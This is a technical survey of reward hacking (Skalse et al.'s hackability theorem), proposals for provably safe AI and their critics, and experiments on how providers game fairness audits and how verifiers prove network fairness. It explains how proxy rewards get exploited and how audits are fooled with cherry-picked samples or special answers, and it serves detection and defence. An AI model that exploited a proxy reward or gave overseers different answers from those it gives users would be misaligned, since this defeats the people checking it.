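"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) compares a proxy reward, which the AI agent optimises, with the true reward, which measures what people want. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The two rewards are "hackable" if there are two policies such that one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy score can never make the true score worse.

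Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point per clean room, and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot must make a definite choice about each room, the proxy is unhackable. A higher proxy score means at least one more clean room out of the attic and bedroom, and the robot can lose at most the kitchen in exchange, so the true reward cannot fall.

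This changes if the robot may choose at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. Its average proxy score is 0.5 and its average true score is 1.5. If it instead cleans only the attic, the proxy score rises to 1 and the true score falls to 1, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy score.

The theorem applies when the set of possible policies includes some policy and everything close to it. Two rewards can then be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. If small changes to the policy can shift these frequencies in any direction, and the two rewards increase in different directions,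 some small change will raise one and lower the other.

The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It still holds if the allowed policies are limited to those that score close to the best possible, or to those that are nearly deterministic. It doesn't hold for a finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, because every true reward then has at least one unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward.

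Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackable" is a strict label. A single badly ranked pair of policies makes a reward hackable, even if training would never come across that pair. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so a dishwashing reward that fails to credit this is not a serious worry. They also say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

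Later work uses a looser definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. It defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leads to a lower true reward than the base policy gets. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method for correcting a proxy rules out hacking in this sense. This guarantee is useful, but it means only that the result will be no worse than the base policy.

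The theorem is about rewards that an agent maximizes, not pass/fail specifications. A pass/fail specification can have no loophole even when the proxy behind it is hackable. Suppose the robot's owner wants at least two clean rooms on average, and the specification requires a proxy score of 2. To pass, the robot must always clean both the attic and the bedroom, which satisfies the owner. However, the specification also rejects a robot that always cleans the attic and kitchen, which would satisfy the owner too. Lowering the threshold to 1 creates a loophole, because a robot that cleans only the attic would then pass.

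A loophole-free specification is possible in principle if its writers are willing to reject some good behaviour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends looking for such "conservative" specifications, which are sufficient for safety without being necessary. It also requires that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, so that further optimisation gains nothing. The difficulty is finding a condition that excludes all harm but still leaves the system useful. This is easy for a cleaning robot with three rooms, but nobody knows how to do it for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on so many facts about the person and the world.

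For rewards learned from human feedback, Skalse and colleagues suggest training the policy in a controlled setting and then validating it before deployment. They suggest this further check even though their theorem sounds like an argument for formal methods.

### The case for guaranteed safety

Despite these difficulties, some researchers want proofs to play a central role in AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose lead authors were David "davidad" Dalrymple and Joar Skalse, argues that developers of the most dangerous systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee would come from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The paper ranks verifiers from Level 0 to Level 10. Automated red teaming is Level 4, a proven limit on the probability of failure is Level 9, and only Levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees.

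The paper compares AI with bridge-building. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory of structures. This is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, because engineers estimate how a bridge will behave and usually add a margin for error.

In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the more ambitious proposal that every component, from sensors and memory chips up, should be provably compliant, and that each larger system's proof should build on the proofs of its parts. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them.

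Another argument for proof comes from computer security. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* argues that a specification doesn't have to list every way an attacker could make a program run their own code, which matters because attackers keep inventing new ones. Imagine an online service that adds positive numbers, with a specification that requires only that its answers be positive. An attacker who could run any code on the service could make it return zero, which would violate the specification. A proof that the service always meets its specification therefore also proves that no attacker can run arbitrary code on it, even by a method nobody has invented yet.

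The argument is valid if the model behind the proof includes the machinery an attacker would exploit. This gives proof an advantage over testing, which has to find each attack separately. But the proof only rules out attacks that give the attacker enough control to break the specification. A service that answered every request with 1 would meet the same specification, and so would one that leaked a customer's password encoded as a positive number. The essay acknowledges that specification writers sometimes overlook a whole aspect of a program's behavior, such as whether its response time leaks secrets. Proof can therefore remove the need to list attacks, but specification writers still have to state everything they want.

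### Objections and replies

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, names Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques. Dickson objects that advocates mostly promise failure rates of 0% for complex AI systems in the physical world. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that this misdescribes *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, in which the specification itself may include probabilities of harm. He is right by that paper's definition, which accepts a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. But a reliable guarantee of a small probability depends on an accurate world model almost as much as a guarantee of zero does, so his reply doesn't resolve the worry about the physical world.

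In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) first argues that modern AI models are too large to verify. He likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing Python programs, but he considers the weights of a modern model completely intractable to reason about. Even a small model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle.

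Proponents have two ways around this. One is to verify each output instead of the network that produced it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well, so checking a model's moves against the rules can be easy even if the model is hard to understand. The other is to replace the network with ordinary software. In his talk, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example: extracting the algorithm that a small network had learned for adding numbers, rewriting it as code, and proving in Dafny that it adds all numbers correctly.

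Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't expect explicit programs to match machine learning at what it does best. If he is right, developers will keep using networks for those tasks and will need another way to make them safe. Checking outputs is the better answer to his objection about size, but it makes the guarantee depend more on the world model and the specification.

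He next objects that with a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out directly which threats matter and why.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives several replies to this kind of objection. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. Every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and other outsiders can challenge them. And if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model.

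The point about explicit assumptions is convincing, because a hidden assumption is no safer than a written one. The last reply is less convincing, because a system needs only one working plan to cause harm and may find it by trial and error, whereas a safety proof requires a model that is accurate for everything the system might do.

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed requiring proof that whatever a DNA synthesis machine makes is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes a more modest version among its easier goals, a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

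The modest version looks feasible because it needs no biology beyond the list of pathogens. Software can compare each order with the list, and a verifier can prove that the comparison is correct. But a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list would pass, and closing this loophole in the specification completely would require the biology that Hatfield-Dodds says nobody has.

People are even harder to model than cells. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, meaning a model that includes everything people might do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests describing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. This is sound if the set is large enough, but it has the same problem as the first bound in the worked example, which allowed combinations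 that could never happen. If the model allows a reader to react to any message in any way, the verifier can't prove that any message is safe. Another commenter on the same post calls it "risible" to claim that useful approximations of this kind are feasible. Nobody has proved that they are impossible, but the proponents haven't yet produced one for human behaviour.

Monitoring a system while it runs is useful even with a proof, because the proof holds only relative to the world model. The monitor detects when the model stops being accurate, so that a simpler backup system can take over. The same commenter likes the monitoring proposal but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This overlooks the proof's dependence on the model, but the word "guaranteed" does leave that out.

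### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical attempt to settle the dispute has been Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple led at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It included a call for teams to develop a general-purpose workflow for producing AI systems with safety guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists that part of the programme as cancelled.

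According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme would make its mathematical tools broader and more powerful instead of paying for specialised AI systems that could use them. Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser. The revised *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still aims at quantitative safety assurances for tasks such as balancing an electricity grid and designing clinical trials.

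The change of plan doesn't refute the proponents and could even help them, since better AI models may make proofs much less work to write. But that would mainly help with the conformance gap, while most of the critics' objections concern the specification and the world model. Cancelling the general-purpose workflow also removed the part of the programme that would have tested the disputed claim most directly.

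The programme now plans to apply its tools to high-impact cybersecurity challenges, where the two sides disagree least. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours verified software, and a commenter who thinks most of the guaranteed-safety plan isn't ready makes an exception for software security. Programs are much easier to model than cells or people because a programming language can have exact rules for what each instruction does. A verifier can use those rules to prove, for example, that a program never writes outside its own memory, without needing a theory of human behaviour.

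## Experiments: gaming fairness constraints and catching it by testing

Most fairness rules only compare a few approval rates, so they can be as exact as a rule about computer memory. This makes compliance easy to check, but a provider can also easily fake it by choosing a favourable metric or grouping, satisfying the rule on average while harming a subgroup, submitting a hand-picked sample of its data, or giving the auditor different answers from those it gives customers.

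When a provider picks its own metric or harms a subgroup that nobody measures, the loophole is in the fairness rule, and every number the provider reports may be true. Selecting data or giving the auditor special answers is called audit manipulation, or fairwashing. Here the deployed system breaks the rule, and the loophole is in the audit, which checks only what the provider submits.

### Choosing the metric and the groups

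Suppose a lender approves 97% of men and 80% of women. The impact ratio is 80/97, or 0.82, so the lender meets the four-fifths rule. But it refuses 20% of women and only 3% of men, so women are almost seven times as likely to be refused. If the lender can choose which rate to report, it will report approvals.

Groupings leave similar room for choice, especially for attributes such as age that have no natural categories. Suppose the lender approves 60% of applicants under 60 and 30% of older ones, and a fifth of its applicants aged 40 and over are 60 or older. If the audit compares people under 40 with everyone else, the approval rates are 60% and 54%, a ratio of 0.9. Moving the boundary to 60 lowers the ratio to 0.5.

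Some metrics are also easier than others to satisfy without treating anyone better. Demographic parity compares approval rates between groups. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, call it the easiest metric to manipulate because it depends only on the decisions, not their accuracy. A lender could meet it by approving some women at random, including women who cannot repay.

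Regulators can prevent some of this by fixing the metric and the groups in advance. That doesn't protect subgroups they didn't think of.

### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, proposed a rule that covers a very large number of subgroups at once. For approval rates, it requires that every subgroup satisfy

(subgroup's share of applicants) × |subgroup's approval rate − overall approval rate| ≤ γ

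where γ is a small number that the rule's writers choose. The lender in the opening section, which met the four-fifths rule by group and by sex while approving only 10% of two subgroups, had an overall approval rate of 45%. Each sex and each group scores 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. Women in group A, whom the lender favours, score 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.11. With γ = 0.03, the lender passes on every single attribute and fails on the subgroups.

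The formula multiplies by the subgroup's share because nobody can reliably measure the approval rate of a tiny group. This creates a smaller loophole. With γ = 0.03 and an overall approval rate of 45%, a lender could refuse every member of a subgroup that makes up 6% of its applicants and still satisfy the constraint.

A fairness constraint can't cover every conceivable set of people, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set it misclassifies. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which kinds of subgroup count. One option is to include every combination of protected attributes. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes give 262,144 combinations, and numerical attributes can give infinitely many subgroups.

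Checking subgroups one by one soon becomes impractical, and Kearns and colleagues proved that no faster method works in general. Suppose a lender approves half of its applicants. If it treats some subgroup differently, membership of that subgroup helps to predict its decisions. Conversely, if a rule based only on protected attributes predicts the decisions with an accuracy of 50% plus γ, then either the people the rule picks out or everyone else must score at least γ/2 on the formula above. Finding an unfair subgroup is therefore equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that beats chance whenever a clearly better-than-chance rule exists, without assuming that any rule fits the data perfectly. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve this problem quickly for every dataset, even when the rules are simple combinations of attributes. The obstacle is computing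 time, since the amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

This is a worst-case result, like the one for verifying neural networks. Ordinary machine learning solves many such problems in practice, so an auditor can train a model to predict the lender's decisions from protected attributes and use its predictions to identify subgroups that may be treated unfairly. Anyone can confirm a subgroup found this way by computing its approval rate. But an unfair subgroup may still exist even if this search finds none.

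Kearns and colleagues used this search to train fairer classifiers through a game between a Learner and an Auditor. In each round, the Learner chooses the classifier that minimizes prediction error plus fairness penalties. The Auditor then looks for the subgroup with the largest violation and puts the whole penalty on it. If both players could always find their best move, the average of the Learner's choices would approach the most accurate mix of classifiers that satisfies the rule.

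They tried a simplified version on data about 1,994 American communities. The classifier predicted which communities were among the 30% with the most violent crime. The Auditor compared false positive rates (how often the classifier wrongly labels a low-crime community as high-crime) across subgroups defined by 18 numerical attributes, mostly about race. A classifier that always predicted low crime would be wrong about 30% of the time. The game produced classifiers ranging from 12% error with a violation of 0.025 to 21% error with no violation that the Auditor could find using linear regression, so fairness to subgroups substantially reduced accuracy. All the results are from the training data.

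Subgroup violations also occur outside artificial examples. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a follow-up study in 2019 found that common fairness algorithms often satisfy the rule for single attributes but substantially violate it for combinations. Nobody had designed those algorithms to harm subgroups; they met constraints that didn't cover combinations.

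### Changing one attribute at a time

Testers can easily check individual fairness because they don't need to know the right decision for each applicant. A tester changes an applicant's protected attribute, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the model's decision changes. If it does, testers call the applicant a discriminatory instance.

*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model predicts no for a 23-year-old and yes for an otherwise identical 33-year-old, which counts as a fairness bug. Whether this difference is unfair is debatable, since people tend to earn more in their thirties, so the test oracle can be too strict.

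Choosing which applicants to test is difficult. The datasets that Du and Chen used allow between 9.2 million and 4 × 10^15 different inputs, and testing every input for the largest would take about 130 years at a million tests per second. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes how the early tools chose inputs. Themis sampled at random. Aequitas first looked for discriminatory instances, then used them as seeds for a second phase of searching. ADF needed access to the model's internals and used gradients to look near the decision boundary, where a small change is most likely to flip the answer. NeuronFair targeted biased neurons instead, because ADF's gradients could shrink to almost nothing.

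*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents a more recent method that borrows from formal verification. Its tool runs a network on a real input but treats the protected attribute as an unknown, and searches for a value that would change the output.

Du and Chen's own method, CausalFT, relies on models often combining a protected attribute with one other feature. In Adult, a set of US census records that most fairness researchers use, age interacts strongly with marital status but much less with education. CausalFT estimates from the training data which feature the protected attribute influences most, and keeps that feature varied while an existing tool alters the others. Du and Chen tested it on 1,296 combinations of dataset, protected attribute, model, tool and metric. It improved the existing tool in 1,209 (93%) and found up to 420 more fairness bugs,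 adding at most about 270 seconds of computing time.

However, CausalFT loosens the definition of a bug. The two applicants it compares may differ in both the protected attribute and the related feature. If a model's output differs between a young single person and an older married one, the reason could be marital status alone. CausalFT's bug counts therefore aren't directly comparable with counts under the strict definition.

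Changing related features along with the protected attribute can keep test cases realistic. If a tester changes only a man's sex in the Adult data, the result can be a woman whose family role is "husband", and the model's prediction for her means little. The method in *Fairness Invariants* (2026) flips the protected attribute and then updates the features that depend on it. Someone has to choose those features, and a wrong choice could make the test miss discrimination or report it where there is none.

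Tests can also run before a provider has a model. *FairLint-DL* (2026) describes a code editor extension that trains a stand-in neural network on the provider's data and tests that network. On the Adult dataset, the influence of protected attributes exceeded the tool's threshold for 96% of the people it analysed, and the impact ratio was 0.58. These figures are a warning about the data, but they don't show how the provider's deployed model will behave.

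A lender can pass every strict test of this kind by removing sex from its model's inputs and relying on correlated features such as occupation. Flipping the applicant's sex then never changes the decision. An impact ratio can reveal the discrimination because it compares outcomes for real groups, so an auditor needs both kinds of test. Even when a tool finds discriminatory instances, it usually shows only that some exist, and not whether the gap between groups is statistically significant, as *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) points out.

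### Submitting a selected sample

All of these methods assume that the auditor has the real data and the real model. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the provider chooses the data. The provider submits a sample of its records, and an auditor computes the sample's impact ratio. A supervisory authority can then compare the sample with the full dataset to check whether it is representative.

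A dishonest provider wants a sample that passes but looks as ordinary as possible. If Q is the full dataset, it looks for the distribution P that solves

minimise distance(P, Q), subject to impact ratio(P) ≥ 0.8

One way to game a fairness test is to submit real records but change how often each kind appears. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and approved 50% of the men and 30% of the women, a ratio of 0.6. A random sample of 100 men and 100 women would contain about 50 approved men and 30 approved women. The lender instead submits a sample with 44 approved men and 36 approved women, which has a ratio of 0.82. Each count is only about 1.3 standard deviations from its expected value, so the sample could easily have arisen by chance. If the records and the sample were both ten times as large, the same change in proportions would put each count about four standard deviations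 from its expected value.

Lafargue and colleagues tried several ways of building such samples on seven datasets, using 5,000 people from Adult and 20,000 from each of the others. Each sample contained 10% or 20% of these people. They used seven statistical tests to compare each sample with the full data. Most of the tests measured the distance between the two and rejected the sample if it was further from the full data than random samples of the same size usually are.

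The table gives the highest impact ratio that any method achieved without failing a single test:

| Dataset | Full data | 10% sample | 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
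| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The provider could reach the 0.8 threshold on three of the seven datasets. Two of them, income and travel time, were already close to it. The fraud data started far below it, but only about 1% of its cases are positive, so changing a few records was enough.

These figures don't give a detection rate. For each target ratio, Lafargue and colleagues drew 100 samples and kept the best one that passed all the tests, so most of the others may have failed. A real provider that knew which tests the authority would use could do the same in private and submit only the best sample.

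Methods that created new records by adjusting existing ones did worse than methods that reused real records. Some of the created records were impossible, such as one with an age of −1. The most effective method replaced records with other real ones from the dataset, always choosing the swap that raised the impact ratio most relative to the distance moved.

Lafargue and colleagues recommend large samples and several different tests. They also advise auditors not to let the provider choose the sample freely, which is the more basic remedy. An authority with access to the full data can compute the impact ratio on all of it, and needs the statistical tests only to decide whether the provider tried to deceive the auditor.

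### Answering the auditor differently

An auditor that sends its own queries to the model avoids samples selected by the provider, but the provider may recognise the queries. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that current practice requires auditors to notify platforms in advance. In their model of an audit, the provider receives all the queries at once, computes the model's real answers, and changes some of them until the two groups have equal approval rates, while customers still get the real answers.

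To detect this, the auditor needs some idea of what honest answers would look like. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this knowledge is useless if the provider has it too. As long as some set of answers is both fair and plausible, the provider can find and submit it. This applies to an auditor who checks answers against a public dataset, because the provider can use the same dataset.

A private dataset with known correct answers works better. The auditor accepts the provider's answers as honest only if

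error of the answers on the private dataset < τ

where τ allows for the mistakes that an honest model would make. A provider that changes answers to look fair will usually make some of them wrong, which raises the error.

How well this works depends on the correct answers themselves. We can picture each possible set of answers as a point, with the correct answers at the centre of a ball of radius τ. The fair sets of answers lie on a flat surface at a distance δ from the centre. The provider moves its real answers to the nearest point on the surface, and the auditor detects the change if this point is outside the ball. If the correct answers are already fair, δ is 0 and the surface passes through the centre. Moving to it never takes the provider's answers further from the correct ones, so the auditor has no chance of noticing. If δ equals τ, the surface only touches the ball, and detection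 is certain. (The formula in the paper for cases in between has an apparent sign error and can give probabilities above 1.)

The experiments used US census data from Minnesota, where models predicted whether people had jobs, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where a model predicted attributes such as smiling. To manipulate the audit, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues applied four standard algorithms for making models fairer, but only to the answers the auditor would receive. Depending on the model and the task, the provider could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, nearly all of the original gap in most cases.

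They then set τ to the error rate of the best model they could train and varied the number of queries from 100 to 5,000. For recognising smiling, the gap the provider could hide shrank towards zero as the queries increased. In the other three settings, some unfairness stayed hidden even with 5,000 queries. Smiling is easy to recognise, so an honest provider's model makes few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict limit. On harder tasks, a provider can pass off its false answers as honest errors. Lending is probably one of the harder tasks, because nobody can reliably predict who will repay.

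### Comparing two sources

Some of the same researchers studied what an auditor can do without a set of correct answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, assumes that the provider has set up a special interface for auditors. An auditor with no other source to compare the interface's answers with cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold.

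The simplest manipulation reports some of the women whom the system refused as approved. Let μ be the true impact ratio, γ the share of women's refusals that the provider changes, and Y the approval rate for men. The auditor then measures

reported ratio = μ(1 − γ) + γ/Y

Suppose a lender approves 50% of men and 12% of women, so that μ is 0.24. Changing 32% of the women's refusals raises their reported approval rate to about 40% and the reported ratio to 0.8. More queries wouldn't help the auditor, since they would only measure the false ratio more precisely. (The paper also has a formula for the smallest manipulation that a single-source auditor will miss, but as printed it gives a negative number.)

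The remedy is a second source of data that the provider doesn't control or can't easily falsify, such as the website that ordinary customers use. The two sources rarely match exactly. For example, a recruitment website might receive only CVs, while the auditors' interface has a field for gender. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues guessed gender from the last letter of French first names, which was right 94.2% of the time. Even an honest provider would therefore produce mismatches in about 5.8% of cases, or 7 in 127. The auditor accuses the provider only if the number of mismatches exceeds a threshold that an honest provider would stay within 95% of the time.

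If p is the accuracy of the matching and the provider falsifies a share γ of the answers, the chance of a mismatch rises from 1 − p to

γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

The experiment used the Adult dataset, with French first names added at random, and a model with an impact ratio of 0.24. Changing 32% of women's refusals let the model pass a single-source audit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report a 70% chance of detection when the auditor uses 127 of its 750 queries for cross-checking. Their formula would give nearly 100% for the same values. One possible reason is that the formula treats γ as a share of all answers, while the provider changed only women's refusals.

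The chance of detection also depends on how the provider cheats:

| Manipulation | Share or strength needed to pass | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Change women's refusals at a fixed rate | 32% | 70% |
| Raise all women's scores | 54% | 57% |
| Change the refused women with the highest scores | 30% | 37% |
| Change each refusal independently at random | 36% | 80% |

With this many cross-checks, a provider that targets the highest-scoring women escapes detection 63% of the time, so Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' conclusion that any manipulation large enough to pass is detectable holds only if the auditor runs more of them. They report 100% detection when the auditor uses more of the 750 queries for cross-checking, but this makes the estimate of the impact ratio much less precise. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many cross-checking queries are needed, both about 340 and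 90% of the total, which would be 675.

Severe discrimination was easier to catch. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the model's impact ratio was close to zero, so the provider had to falsify a large share of its answers. Detection was then nearly certain for almost every way of dividing the queries.

The method fails if the provider can influence the auditor's estimate of the matching accuracy. In the example above, the formula predicts about 43 mismatches in 127 cases. If the provider convinced the auditor that the name-guessing was only 66% accurate, the auditor would expect that many from an honest provider. The auditor also has to look like an ordinary customer on the website, or the provider can falsify those answers too.

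All of these experiments simulated the dishonest provider. In practice, researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. These discrepancies don't prove an intention to deceive. The researchers found them only because they had two sources to compare.

### What a passed audit shows

If the provider is honest and the auditor samples at random, a passed audit is ordinary statistical evidence about the metric and groups measured, and its strength depends on the sample size. Suppose the auditor examines 500 men and 500 women and finds approval rates of 50% and 40%. The measured ratio is exactly 0.8, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.92. To be 95% confident that the true ratio is at least 0.8, the auditor would need to measure a ratio of about 0.9. The audit provides little evidence about subgroups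 or other metrics, though a subgroup search that finds no violations makes large ones less likely.

If the provider is dishonest, the same result may show only that it could assemble fair-looking data or answers. When the provider controls the interface, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the behavior it chooses to show. The auditor can still limit how much unfairness the provider hides by drawing the sample from the full data, keeping a private set of correct answers, or comparing the answers with those that customers get. In the experiments, the most a provider could hide under these limits ranged from almost nothing on an easy task to gaps of 10 percentage points or more on harder ones.

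The auditor usually doesn't know which kind of provider it is dealing with, and a provider that was honest during the audit can change its model afterwards. Cryptographic proofs that the audited model is the deployed one would address both problems, but they need the provider's cooperation.

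## Experiments: proving that a model is fair

A dishonest provider can give an auditor a flattering sample or false answers, but neither works on a verifier that has the model's weights. The verifier doesn't need real applicants because it searches every application the model could receive for a case of unequal treatment. If there is none, it returns a proof.

### The fairness query

Most of this work concerns the strict version of individual fairness. Do two applicants exist who differ only in a protected attribute and receive different decisions? Call the applicants x and x′, and suppose the network approves anyone whose score is above zero. The solver looks for values of x and x′ that meet four conditions:

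- Every attribute of x and x′ lies within its permitted range.
- x and x′ have the same value for every unprotected attribute.
- x and x′ have different values for at least one protected attribute.
- One of the two scores is above zero and the other is below it.

If no such pair exists, the network is fair in this sense for every application within the ranges.

The query contains two copies of the network, so a network with 100 ReLUs becomes a problem with 200. Both applicants can also take any values in the permitted ranges. Verifying robustness is usually easier, because the verifier fixes one input and searches only its neighbourhood.

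### Splitting the inputs and shrinking the network

In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) tried to answer this query for 25 small networks, most from the data science site Kaggle. When they gave the whole query to the solver Z3, it settled it for only one network within 30 hours. Splitting the inputs into smaller regions didn't help by itself, because each region still involved the full network.

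Their tool, Fairify, therefore also shrinks the network in each region. In the worked example from the theory section, the unit ReLU(2x − 1) always returns 0 when x is at most 0.5, so a verifier can delete it from that half of the problem. Fairify uses interval arithmetic to find such units, then uses the solver to check individual units that interval arithmetic can't settle. Deleting units that always return 0 doesn't change any decision in the region. Z3 then has 100 seconds to find a counterexample in the remaining network or prove that there is none.

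If Z3 runs out of time, Fairify also deletes units that stayed inactive in 1,000 simulated runs and look unlikely to matter. Any resulting proof covers only the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the reduced network instead of the original, and the proof would then cover the deployed model.

One counterexample in a region means that the whole network is unfair, whereas a proof for the whole network requires a proof for every region. The results were:

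| Dataset (protected attribute) | Networks | Neurons | Refuted in 30 minutes | Refuted in a one-hour rerun | Undecided | Proved fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing (age) | 8 | 35–318 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| German credit (sex) | 5 | 23–138 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Adult income (race) | 12 | 10–221 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Biswas and Rajan say they "verified" 19 networks in the first run, but they mean that Fairify reached a verdict for each one, and every verdict was "unfair".

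Proofs for single regions can still be useful. For one German credit network with 24 neurons, Fairify proved 199 of 201 regions fair and found counterexamples in the other two, so a developer would know where to look. But each Adult network had 16,000 regions, and Fairify settled fewer than 5% of them in the first run.

The counterexamples may also be unlikely people. One pair is two 89-year-olds who each work 59 hours a week and, according to Biswas and Rajan, differ only in race. The network put them in different classes, so it breaks the rule as written. That matters to a lender only if people like them will apply.

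### Training a network to pass

Since ordinary training rarely produces a network that passes verification, some researchers have changed the training. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) joins two copies of a network into one "product" network, whose output shows whether the copies' decisions differ. An existing verifier can check this network like any other. The product network also gives an upper limit on how far the two scores can differ, which training can use as a penalty.

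Their verifier is sound and complete, and their networks had two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons. They measured fairness as the share of regions with no counterexample, where each region is one combination of the categorical attributes. For applicants who differ only in the protected attribute, the penalty had a large effect:

| Dataset | Regions proved, ordinary training | Regions proved, with penalty | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with penalty |
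|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.8% | 97.9% | 84.6% | 82.3% |
| German credit | 14.8% | 92.6% | 75.3% | 72.7% |
| COMPAS | 47.2% | 100% | 68.3% | 65.1% |
| Law school | 34.2% | 70.1% | 87.6% | 84.9% |

A network that refuses everyone would also score 100%, since it never treats two people differently. Khedr and Shoukry therefore also report approval rates. On Adult, the share of people given the positive label fell only from 20.8% to 18.1%, so the network was not simply refusing everyone.

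Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, try to train a fair network without having to verify it afterwards. They start from an untrained network that Fairify has proved fair, and randomly change some people's recorded protected attribute during training. They argue that if the rate of these changes is right, the network doesn't learn to use the attribute, so it stays fair. Training on the Adult data took about 122 seconds, 2% longer than ordinary training.

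Fairify proved all six of Zhang and Sun's starting networks fair, in 2.3 to 38.1 minutes each. But the starting network for Adult was 75.4% accurate, about what a network would get by predicting a low income for everyone, and a network that gives everyone the same answer is trivially fair. Zhang and Sun then describe the trained networks as "already proven individually fair", but their published argument doesn't prove this. Their main theorem establishes only that a network is "expected to be" fair after an update, and it relies on averages over the random replacements and on small training steps. A single update can depart from the average, and one unfairly treated pair of applicants anywhere in the input range breaks strict fairness.

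The test evidence for them is good, though. Zhang and Sun changed the protected attribute of every person in the test data, and no decision changed in any of nine combinations of dataset and attribute. With ordinary training, the share of people whose decision stayed the same ranged from 25.6% to 96.8%. By the rule of three, finding no changed decisions among the 200 people in the German credit test set limits the failure rate to about 1.5%, and finding none among the roughly 43,700 in the health insurance set limits it to about 0.007%. Those limits apply to people like the ones in the data, not to every possible applicant.

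### Why tests and proofs give such different percentages

Zhang and Sun's network for the Adult data, trained in the ordinary way, gave 96.6% of test subjects the same decision when only their race was changed. Khedr and Shoukry could prove only 1.8% of regions fair for their ordinary Adult network. The networks differ, so the figures don't directly compare testing with proof, but both could be true of a single network. The test result is a share of people, whereas a region fails if it contains even one bad pair, however unlikely that pair is.

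Khedr and Shoukry compared the two more directly, searching for unfair pairs first near the training data and then across the whole input range, using a rule that also allows small differences in numerical attributes. In two of five settings, the search near the training data found no unfair pairs, so anyone relying on it alone would have called both networks fair. When they searched the whole range in those settings, they could prove only 66% and 57% of regions fair.

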